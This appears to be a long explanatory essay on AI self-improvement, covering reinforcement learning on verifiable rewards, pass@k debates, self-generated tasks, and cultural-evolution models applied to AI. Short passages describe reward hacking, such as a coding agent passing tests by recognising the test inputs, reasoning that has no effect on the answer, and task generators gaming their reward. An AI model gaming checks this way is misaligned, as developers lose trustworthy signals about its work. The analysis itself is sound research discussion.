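Zelikman and colleagues brought a simple form of the loop to language models in *STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning with Reasoning* (2022). Their model wrote out its reasoning for a set of questions with known answers, and they kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. Where the model failed, they told it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. They then trained the original model on the reasoning they had kept, and repeated the procedure with the trained model. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, scored 72.5 percent on a test of common-sense questions this way, compared with 60 percent when they trained it to answer without reasoning.

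The questions in that test have five possible answers, so bad reasoning can lead to the right one by luck. Later work therefore concentrated on tasks whose answers are harder to guess. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, without worked solutions, and its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

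A common version has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula. If attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its *advantage* is essentially

advantage = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

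Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues point out that this is most likely to happen with problems just beyond the model's ability. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 85 percent of the time. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. So as the model improves, its developer has to keep finding harder problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

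### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Since the loop can only reinforce what the model has already managed to do at least once, it may not create abilities at all. Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

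pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.02 on each independent attempt, pass@1 is 2 percent, but pass@100 is about 87 percent. A model that seems unable to solve a problem may therefore be able to solve it, but only rarely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@*k* at large *k* as a measure of coverage, meaning the range of problems a model can solve at all.

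Training can make a system better at one problem and worse at another. In a hypothetical test, it might raise the chance of solving problem A from 30 to 90 percent but lower the chance of solving problem B from 2 percent to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 | 58 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 | 93 percent | 50 percent |

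In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the *base models* from which that training started. In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

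Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 very hard problems that a base model had occasionally solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. On the AIME, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning solved. Distillation from a stronger model, in contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation can add new ones.

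If they are right, each base model allows only a limited gain, and developers need better pretraining or a better teacher to raise the limit. But reliability is still very valuable, because without a verifier, a user can't pick out the one correct answer among 256. On long tasks, a gain in reliability can also look like a new ability. If a task has 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes without error in 8 percent of attempts, compared with 61 percent for a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time.

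The first major reply was that Yue's models had not trained for long enough. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They called this method ProRL and reported that the model learned to solve problems its base model could not, especially where the base model had been weak.

Chen Yang (2026) tested both sides' evidence in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examining nine published models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one model showed a statistically sound crossover, meaning that it led with few attempts but trailed with many. That result was narrow and did not hold after a correction for testing nine models. The length limits also distort the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, the base model that ProRL started from ran out of space in 30.6 percent of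 its attempts, compared with 2.0 percent for the ProRL model.

Yang then allowed 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with one of the main training sets. The ProRL model fell behind its base model, starting somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts, so long training did not remove the effect in at least this case. Another model of the same size also fell behind its base model, but two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss within 128 attempts.

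The average covers large differences between problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang traced the whole drop in performance when models get many attempts to 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses occur because, on problems at the edge of a model's ability, training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it happens to sample the rare right one.

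*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), by Shan Yang, a researcher without an institution, compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they had started from to find where first-attempt gains come from. Where the starting model often ran out of space, 82 percent of the change at the tighter limits came from whether models finished within them. Where it had enough space, the trained model was mostly just right more often. Problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets, after subtracting the reverse cases. Failing eight attempts is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, so this measure should, if anything, overstate new abilities. The main physics set contained only problems that a related model could sometimes solve, which limits how many new abilities could appear there, but a check on 671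 unfiltered problems addressed this.

The clearest counterexample comes from a specialised task, writing formal specifications of what programs should do. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights, given 256 attempts per problem, solved 85.7 percent of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3 percent after. Of the 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained model's lead narrowed at the largest numbers of attempts, mainly because it had few problems left to solve.

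A little outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on five models. In each round, they identified problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to just 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This supports Yue's distinction, since the new approaches came from a teacher, but it also shows that reinforcement learning may need only a little teaching to produce such gains.

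The evidence therefore favours Yue and colleagues on competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well and where most of the gain from reinforcement learning is in reliability. Reinforcement learning seems able to add more on tasks that the starting model does badly. None of these experiments used a frontier model, and frontier developers can do far more training on far more kinds of task.

### Models that set their own tasks

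Finding enough problems of the right difficulty takes human work, so researchers have tried having models write the problems too. In Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, a model proposes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. A typical task gives a Python function and an input and asks for the output. Running the code supplies the right answer, and the model earns a reward for proposing tasks that it solves only some of the time. Zhao and colleagues reported that a coding model with 7 billion weights gained an average of about 10 percentage points on mathematics and programming tests.

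R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, uses the same division of labour for mathematics questions, but it has no program to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct. Over three rounds, the average score of a model with 4 billion weights rose from 42.6 to 49.1 percent on mathematics tests, with most of the gain in the first round. As the questions got harder, the share of these most frequent answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent, so the model trained on more and more errors.

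Systems that train on self-made tasks often stop improving, and some fail completely. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long runs to problem generators that learn to earn their reward without producing useful problems. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) examined the filter that decides which self-made tasks enter training. When the researchers removed it, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever reward they used. The same happened in a programming language with only 15 operators, so quirks of Python were not the cause. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes from this work that collapse is the normal result when either the filter or the reward fails.

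The model that writes the problems also tends to repeat itself. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports that a generator told only to vary its tasks falls back on a few familiar patterns, so its developers give the generator a randomly chosen specification for each task, such as the subject and the number of tools. Other successors use more outside data. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few uses examples with known answers, and SPICE takes its questions and answers from existing documents. This research is moving away from the "zero data" approach described for the early systems.

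Even those early systems started from models that had been trained on a large part of the web. Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead started with two networks whose weights were random. One wrote programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. As they used more computation, the second network's loss on several kinds of natural data fell predictably, although it had never trained on natural data. They call this a proof of concept, and the predictable fall in loss does not yet mean the model is useful.

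Any game lost to a stronger opponent is useful training for a system learning Go, but a mathematics problem that a system writes for itself can be hard because it is ambiguous, wrong or pointless.

### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton argue that learning from experience will nevertheless become the main source of progress. They say that in mathematics, coding and science, little of the remaining human data can improve a strong system, and that imitation can't produce discoveries humans haven't made. For example, a system trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms, and only experiments would take it further. They conclude that future systems need data that improves as the systems get stronger, and that the systems can get this data by interacting with the world.

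Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They want to extend this beyond mathematics with agents that learn continually for months or years and receive rewards based on measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. They suggest a second network could combine such measurements into a reward that fits what a user wants, and adjust it using the user's feedback.

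They admit that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended reality. They believe that today's agents make this possible because they can use computers and reason in language. Investors are funding the idea, including Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has backed Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence. The company aims to build systems whose learning isn't limited by human-generated data.

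The findings of Yue and colleagues are the most direct challenge to this argument as a forecast of rapid progress. They suggest that language models have so far gained little from their own attempts that was not already in the human data. But Yue and colleagues say one possible reason is that the models lack extended interaction with an environment. If so, current methods fall short because they give models too little experience.

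In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the rewards Silver and Sutton propose. Like them, he is discussing systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, unlike today's language models, which get most of theirs from human text. He expects such a system to act ruthlessly whether or not it thinks explicitly about its reward. Byrnes is concerned with safety, but a reader's comment on his essay suggests that developers may have to stop systems from exploiting their rewards before reinforcement learning can produce extreme capabilities. If so, the pace of progress would depend on how quickly developers can design better rewards. Byrnes thinks ordinary debugging can correct much of the cheating seen in current models.

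### Limits of learning from rewards

The loop works best when answers are easy to check, such as with proofs, code and problems with known answers. For an essay, a business plan or a choice of research topic, developers often use another language model as the judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that the judge's competence then limits the quality of the reward. Over many rounds, the learner can also drift towards the judge's preferences, as Yi and colleagues' models trained on filtered data drifted towards their verifier's estimate.

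Even an exact check that is easy to run may measure the wrong thing. In *reward hacking*, a system earns the reward without doing the task. A coding agent might pass every test by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, and training would then make this trick more common. The problem can be harder to see when the answer is right. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) shows that a model can learn to give correct answers while its written reasoning is impossible to check or has no effect on the answer. Such reasoning would be poor training data for the next model.

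Falling variety matters because the next round can only reinforce solutions that the model still produces. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same mathematics problems 20 times over. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its first-attempt score on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Stopping early would have avoided much of this loss with almost no reduction in first-attempt accuracy. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests. This works only if the training rule penalises wrong answers outright, because eight failures all score the same as their average, which leaves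 the model nothing to learn from. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that also learns from wrong answers, and reports a lead over the base model that widens as the number of attempts grows.

It is less clear how far a skill carries over to tasks a model did not train on. All 20 models in Shan Yang's study had trained on competition mathematics. Where the starting models had enough space to finish their answers, greater reliability added about 8 percentage points on competition mathematics but only about 3 on physics, though the two figures were calculated slightly differently. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could solve several kinds of algebra problem separately. Reinforcement learning taught it to solve longer chains of these problems only if its earlier training had included some short chains. This conflicts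 with other work in which no such examples were necessary. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training mainly changes how often a model uses each of its strategies, and proves that this can help or harm its performance on other tasks. For example, a strategy that works well in algebra may be a poor way to start a physics problem.

When skills do not transfer, developers have to build tasks and verifiers for each one. Reinforcement learning can then bring very fast progress in mathematics and programming, while other abilities improve only as quickly as people find ways to score them.

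## Learning across generations: what theories of human culture predict

Over thousands of years, people have become far better at most of what they do, even without an exact score to measure it, mostly by learning from each other. In *cumulative culture*, each generation learns from the last, adds something, and passes on more than any one person could invent. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how hunters in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Small mistakes ruined the arrow.

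Human culture is the longest-running case of learning from earlier outputs, and researchers have built formal models of when it grows, stalls or shrinks. Applying this work to AI takes some care because a developer can copy an AI model's weights exactly and run many copies at once. Those copies have all had the same training, though, and even rival models learn from much the same text.

### How many learners a skill needs

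In Henrich's model, each of the *N* learners in a population tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount *a*. But results vary, with a spread of *b*, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its long tail on the side of higher skill. The average of this curve lies 0.577*b* above the typical result, and the best of *N* results lies, on average, a further *b* ln *N* above that. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

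change = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if *N* is greater than e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). The table uses *a* = 7 and *b* = 1, which gives a threshold of about 616 learners.

| Learners | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 |
| 616 | 0 |
| 1,000 | +0.49 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 |
| 1 million | +7.39 |

With a constant population, skill rises by the same amount in every generation, so progress in the model does not accelerate on its own. Each tenfold increase in learners adds 2.3 points to the gain. For the gains to keep growing, the population has to keep multiplying, or learners have to copy better or vary more.

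Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were learning each skill. In the model, 800 learners are enough for a skill with an *a*/*b* of 7 to improve slowly, but a skill with an *a*/*b* of 8 needs about 1,670 learners to avoid declining. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

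Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They point out that the result depends on learners copying the best person. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or copy the most common behaviour, larger populations are no more skilled. Field studies suggest that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had partly allowed for this. If people copy their parents part of the time and the best person otherwise, his model predicts slower change but the same threshold.

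The evidence from Tasmania is also thin. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes they kept making. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, two found the predicted link.

Defenders of the model replied that some of the negative studies had looked at highly interconnected groups without measuring the connections. When groups are connected, a census of one is a poor measure of how many people its members can learn from. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dismissed the "Tasmanian effect" as a red herring in *Reply to Henrich et al*.

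Fay, De Kleine and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment whose results also conflicted with the model. Participants built paper planes after looking at one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Flight distance improved over the generations only when participants saw a single plane, perhaps because several were too much to keep in mind. A critic objected that people in real life choose whom to copy, for example by reputation. In *Reply to Martens* (2019), the researchers called this plausible but wanted more evidence.

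So the model's account of prehistory is doubtful. It may fit AI development better, because its most criticised assumption resembles how developers score thousands of attempts and train the next AI system on the best ones.

The model is hard to apply to AI because of the spread, *b*. For an exact copy, *a* and *b* are both zero, so skill stays the same however many copies there are. Copies count as separate learners only if they try different things. If a developer runs a million agents whose similar training halves *b* from 1 to 0.5, and *a* is still 7, they gain 0.20 per generation, less than the 0.49 that a thousand more varied learners gain. If the agents also lose only half as much in copying, so that *a* is 3.5, their gain rises to 3.70. Large numbers of agents can therefore speed up progress a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how different their attempts are and how much of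 a good result the next generation keeps.

### Copying, learning costs and combination

In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland simulated a population that could lose, refine, combine and invent skills. In their model, the main limit was instead how accurately skills were copied, and small improvements in accuracy could start a culture accumulating.

Better copying raises the level a culture can reach, but doesn't by itself make the culture more inventive. Suppose a population invents five skills per generation and loses 10 percent of its existing skills through imperfect copying. Its stock levels off at about 50 skills, where losses match inventions. If it loses only 1 percent, the stock levels off at about 500. With perfect copying there is no ceiling, but the stock still grows by only five skills per generation.

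In Alex Mesoudi's 2011 model, newcomers need longer to master a culture's knowledge as it accumulates, but they have only one lifetime. Eventually they spend all their time learning what is already known and have none left to add to it. Inventions that make learning faster, such as better teaching, can raise the limit on how much knowledge the culture accumulates.

In the economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 model, new ideas come from combining old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500. Because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas, progress could accelerate for a while, but it is eventually limited by how many combinations people have the resources to develop and test.

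The features that set AI apart from human learners affect each model differently:

| Model | Exact copies of weights | Many agents | Similar training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henrich: number of learners | Stop skills declining, but add none | Increase the gain with the logarithm of their number | Reduces the spread and can cancel the benefit of numbers |
| Lewis and Laland: accuracy of copying | Remove most of the loss | Matter less as a safeguard against loss | Gives the agents the same gaps and errors |
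| Mesoudi: cost of learning | Let every copy share the cost of one training run | Can divide up new material among themselves | Makes it easier to use each other's work |
| Weitzman: combining ideas | Give every copy ideas from many fields | Can test more combinations | Makes the agents likely to try the same combinations |

Mesoudi's prediction changes the most when applied to AI. A human expert's knowledge dies with the expert, and each student has to start from the beginning. A developer can pay to train a model once and then run any number of copies. The developer has to pay again to train a new model from scratch, but that training doesn't have to fit into a human lifetime.

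In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue that AI systems can connect knowledge from communities separated by language or discipline, and so find combinations that people would miss. Weitzman's limit still applies, because somebody has to find out which combinations work. A program can test a combination of two algorithms in minutes, but a combination of two drugs needs a clinical trial.

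Exact copying is also limited to weights and files. When a developer trains a new model on an older model's text, or one agent reads another's report, the learner again has to reconstruct a skill from examples and can lose some of it.

Artificial agents can also accumulate skills in this way. In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of reinforcement-learning agents on small simulated tasks. The agents could learn from the previous generation's behaviour and explore for themselves. When the two were suitably balanced, later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This is an early demonstration on simple tasks, but it suggests that performance can depend on how experience is divided between generations as well as on the total amount.

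### Where chains of learners end up

Copying errors are partly systematic because people tend to misremember things as more familiar than they were. Over many generations, this bias can keep a culture away from the best solution even when that solution is easy to find.

Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, measured this effect with virtual arrowheads. They arranged 1,000 people in 100 chains of ten. Each participant briefly saw the previous person's design, rebuilt it from memory, then tried four variations and saw their scores. Another 250 people only copied designs, which showed what shape people drift towards without scores to guide them.

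The researchers changed which shape scored best from one group of chains to the next. When it was close to the shape people drifted towards, the average score was 950. When it was furthest away, the average was 856. The chains stopped improving after about three generations, even though the scores rose smoothly towards a single best design. Thompson and Griffiths' model predicts that a chain will settle at

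final design = familiar design + *w* × (best design − familiar design)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It rises when people copy more accurately or learn more from their own trials. In the experiment, *w* was about one third, so the chains moved only that fraction of the way from the familiar shape to the best one.

Perfect copying would remove this pull towards the familiar, but AI systems that pass on text or pictures are still subject to it. *'Visual elevator music'* (Elgammal, 2026) describes an experiment in which Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected a program that turns text into images with one that turns images into text, and let them run in a loop. A prompt about a prime minister struggling to sell a fragile peace deal ended as a picture of an empty formal room. Whatever the starting prompt, the loop soon arrived at a few generic themes, such as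 city skylines, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes.

This narrowing happened without retraining, so it is separate from the loss of variety that training on model output can cause. Elgammal concludes that cultural stagnation is already happening, but the experiment can't show that much because nothing in the loop rewarded a good picture. In Thompson and Griffiths' terms, *w* was zero, so only the familiar remained. When agents pass along program code and test it at every step, the tests can counteract this pull toward the familiar.

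Language models are biased towards certain kinds of content, and some of these biases come from people. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories from earlier experiments in which people passed them along a chain. ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of material that people do, including threats, bad news and details that fit gender stereotypes. If chains of models keep what chains of people keep, adding models to human culture will do less to correct its blind spots than one might hope.

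### What people learn from machines

Some machine discoveries do enter human culture. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues review research on professional Go players, in which a superhuman program rated the quality of their decisions. Decision quality hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players imitated AlphaGo, but they also began to make moves unlike both its play and earlier human play.

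In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a discovery can last after the machine is gone. Their 1,155 participants moved through networks of points, receiving a reward or penalty at each step. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach large rewards later. People rarely find it because they avoid the first loss. A learning program found it after practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while human participants completed about six in the same time.

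The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Later players could see how well earlier ones had scored and choose one to learn from, but were not told which were machines. In the second generation of the populations with machines, 90 percent of players chose to learn from a machine.

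The strategy survived through every later generation in 9 of these 15 populations, while in the other 6 people learned it and then lost it. In the populations without machines, only one of 600 participants discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. Four generations after the machines, the populations that had started with them still scored more than 200 points higher on average. Every network was new, so people must have learned a general method, and between 30 and 50 percent of them could describe it in words.

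Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that a machine discovery can change human practice if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. The strategy in the experiment fully met all three conditions, since it fits into one sentence and participants could see the scores, but six of the 15 populations still lost it within four generations. The researchers contrast the strategy with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use AlphaFold's predictions but have not yet learned to make comparable ones by intuition.

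A discovery that people can learn from speeds progress more than an answer they can only look up. Go players could build on AlphaGo's ideas and add their own moves, which gave later players and programs more to learn from. When people can't learn the method, further progress on it depends on the machines and their builders.

### When AI makes people's work more alike

The benefit could reverse if everyone learns from the same AI. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's knowledge-collapse model, people contribute less because they make less effort. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) instead consider what happens when people's results become more alike.

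They extend Henrich's model by assuming that AI reduces both the loss in copying and the spread of results. People can use AI as a *complement*, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a *substitute*, letting it produce most of the result. In one comparison, using AI as a complement cuts the loss by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, while using it as a substitute cuts both by 50 percent. The table applies these cuts to the earlier example with 1,000 learners, a loss of 7 and a spread of 1.

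| Use of AI | Average shortfall from the person copied | Gain per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.42 | 0.49 |
| Complement | 5.05 | 1.51 |
| Substitute | 3.21 | 0.24 |

Using AI as a substitute helps the average learner most at first but then halves the rate at which skill grows, while using it as a complement triples that rate. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, a population that used AI as a substitute also led at first, but one that used it as a complement pulled ahead after 18 generations.

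In their model, people also switch to whichever kind of use seems to bring others better results. If everyone can copy everyone, substitution takes over because each user is better off with it in the short run. Complementary use spreads only when people learn mostly within their own group (more than about 90 percent of the time in one set of simulations). Groups that preserve variety then have time to outperform the others and attract imitators.

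In this model, whether AI slows cultural progress depends on how much it cuts the spread compared with the loss. In the example with 1,000 learners, AI slows progress only if it cuts the spread by a percentage at least 94 percent as large as the percentage by which it cuts the loss. With a million learners, about 49 percent is enough, because a large population gets more of its progress from rare, exceptional results. Nobody has measured either cut over generations of real learners. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's model and their extension lack strong empirical support.

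They also leave out the speed of each generation. If substitution halves the gain per generation but people get through three generations in the time one used to take, skill grows 50 percent faster per year. The loss of variety would then reduce the speed-up but not cancel it. It would matter more once people had exhausted the improvements that are easy to reach from familiar ideas.

### A slowdown at the human level, or a jump?

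Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from cumulative culture. Some describe a *culture overhang*, a large store of human knowledge that a new AI system can learn much faster than people built it up. Ideas survive in a culture only if people can learn them, remember them and combine them with others. If AI systems learn in a broadly similar way, these ideas should be easy for them to learn and use too. AI systems should then progress quickly to the edge of what people know and a little beyond, but more slowly after that, because nobody has yet put the next ideas into a form that is easy to learn. People might then find it fairly easy to keep up.

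A culture overhang is different from an abundance of data. If people in 1500 had been recording everything they did for centuries, an AI system built then would have had plenty of data to train on but very little science to learn. On this view, much of the rapid progress of today's systems is a one-time gain from the quality of what people had already worked out.

The same overhang can support a forecast of sudden progress. A weak system may read every book and still be unable to tell good ideas from bad ones. If a somewhat better system can tell them apart, it could start using all the knowledge in those books at once, so a small gain in learning ability would produce a large gain in capability.

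Another argument for a jump starts from human evolution. People are close relatives of chimpanzees, yet have had far more effect on the world. Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and colleagues have simulated how this could happen. In their model, larger brains can hold more useful knowledge, and having more knowledge to learn from others makes larger brains worth their drawbacks. In the right conditions, the two reinforce each other, and a population comes to hold far more knowledge than its members could discover alone. By analogy, AI systems may need to become good enough at learning individually before they have much worth passing on. After that, they could improve quickly by learning from each other. The analogy depends on the theory being right, though, and cumulative culture is one of several explanations for human success.

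The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the human jump had a cause that cannot recur in AI. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. Culture gave humans a second form of inheritance besides genes, and a much faster one. AI development has had a similar form of inheritance from the beginning, since models learn from human writing and developers keep the data, code and weights of earlier systems. AI therefore can't make a sudden gain by acquiring it.

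Steven Byrnes replied in 2025 that this argument overlooks where the knowledge came from. Language models got most of theirs from people, but humanity developed science and technology without an outside teacher. A future AI system might do the same by continuing to learn on its own, inventing concepts and building on them. That would be a new ability, and progress could jump when a system gained it.

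Pope is right that inheritance is not new for AI, which weakens any forecast based only on the difference between apes and humans. But a way to pass on discoveries doesn't guarantee a supply of new ones. Byrnes's argument is about that supply, and the slowdown forecast also depends on it, because it assumes that AI systems will be much worse at finding new knowledge than at absorbing old knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, but it played a game with exact rules. The case for a slowdown is stronger in fields where each new idea needs a long experiment or expert judgement, because an AI system that has caught up with human knowledge must still wait for the same slow tests as everyone else.

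## When inherited results make the next improvement easier

The models of cultural evolution track how much a population knows, but not how much work each further gain takes. *From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026), by Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind, makes that work its main quantity. In his terms, a system with a good *grasp* of a task succeeds with little work, while one that succeeds by *grind* needs a lot. A chess novice may have to calculate for a long time to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once. Earlier outputs can speed up AI progress in a lasting way if they turn grind into grasp for the task of making the next AI system.

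### Measuring what an inherited result saves

Sunehag starts from *least work*, the smallest number of computing steps a system needs to reach a required standard on a task. Any comparison also has to fix how much outside help comes with the task, because a hint can replace work. For example, a system given the full answer only has to read it.

Now take two copies of a system that differ in one stored component, such as a chess engine with and without its book of analysed openings. The component is *work-reducing information* if

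least work without it − least work with it > 0

The work of making the component is a separate cost and doesn't enter this difference.

A component can be a short method as well as a store of old answers. In one of Sunehag's examples, each cell in a long row contains a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, and a sum of 2 becomes 0. Working out one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the values of the cells in between cancel out, leaving the sum of the cell's starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program with this shortcut only has to read along 1,025 cells. The shortcut is equally short for a row of any length, and it saves more work on longer rows.

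Training can also save work by making success more frequent. Suppose every attempt takes the same amount of work and a checker recognises correct answers. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one correct answer, while a model that succeeds in 40 percent needs 5. Both models may be able to produce the same answers. So reinforcement learning that makes a model more reliable saves work, even where it adds no new abilities.

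### A hundred tasks that never get cheaper

Sunehag uses *cumulative deepening* for a history in which each achievement is harder to reach from the original starting point than the last, while inherited products reduce the work it takes. Let *D*ₜ be the least work for achievement *t* from the original starting point, and *S*ₜ the work that inherited products save on it. The history must satisfy

*D*ₜ₊₁ > *D*ₜ and *S*ₜ > 0

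at every stage compared. His simplest example is a machine that reads a row of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. The first task covers one digit, the second covers two, and so on. Reading a digit takes one unit of work and reporting takes another. If the machine keeps its last answer and its place in the row, it only has to read the new digit and report.

| Task | Work when starting afresh | Work with the last result kept | Saving |
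|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 99 |
| All 100 tasks | 5,150 | 200 | 4,950 |

Keeping the last result removes 96 percent of the total work, yet task 100 costs exactly as much as task 2. The next task gets cheaper only if

*S*ₜ₊₁ − *S*ₜ > *D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ

which means that the saving has to grow faster than the difficulty. Here both grow by one unit per task. With constant resources, the machine would finish tasks at a constant rate forever.

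The size of a saving is therefore poor evidence of acceleration. Someone who recorded only the last column would see inheritance become more valuable with every task. Similarly, a laboratory's AI tools could save it more hours each year, compared with working without them, while each new model took as much effort as the one before.

### When a successor is better at making successors

*Recursive gain* applies the same accounting to the task of improving an AI system. Let *w*ₜ(*q*) be the least work that system *t* needs for an improvement of size *q* over itself. There is recursive gain if system *t* helped to produce system *t* + 1 and

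*w*ₜ₊₁(*q*) < *w*ₜ(*q*)

Inherited results also make the next improvement easier if they allow a larger improvement for the same work and information. Sunehag uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when these gains continue from one generation to the next.

He measures each improvement against the system that made it because a fixed target gets closer as systems improve. A system with 150 points on a capability index can probably produce a 152-point successor with less work than a 130-point system could, since it has only 2 points to gain instead of 22. The proper test is whether going from 150 to 152 takes less work than going from 130 to 132. Even this test assumes that 2 points are the same amount of progress at both levels.

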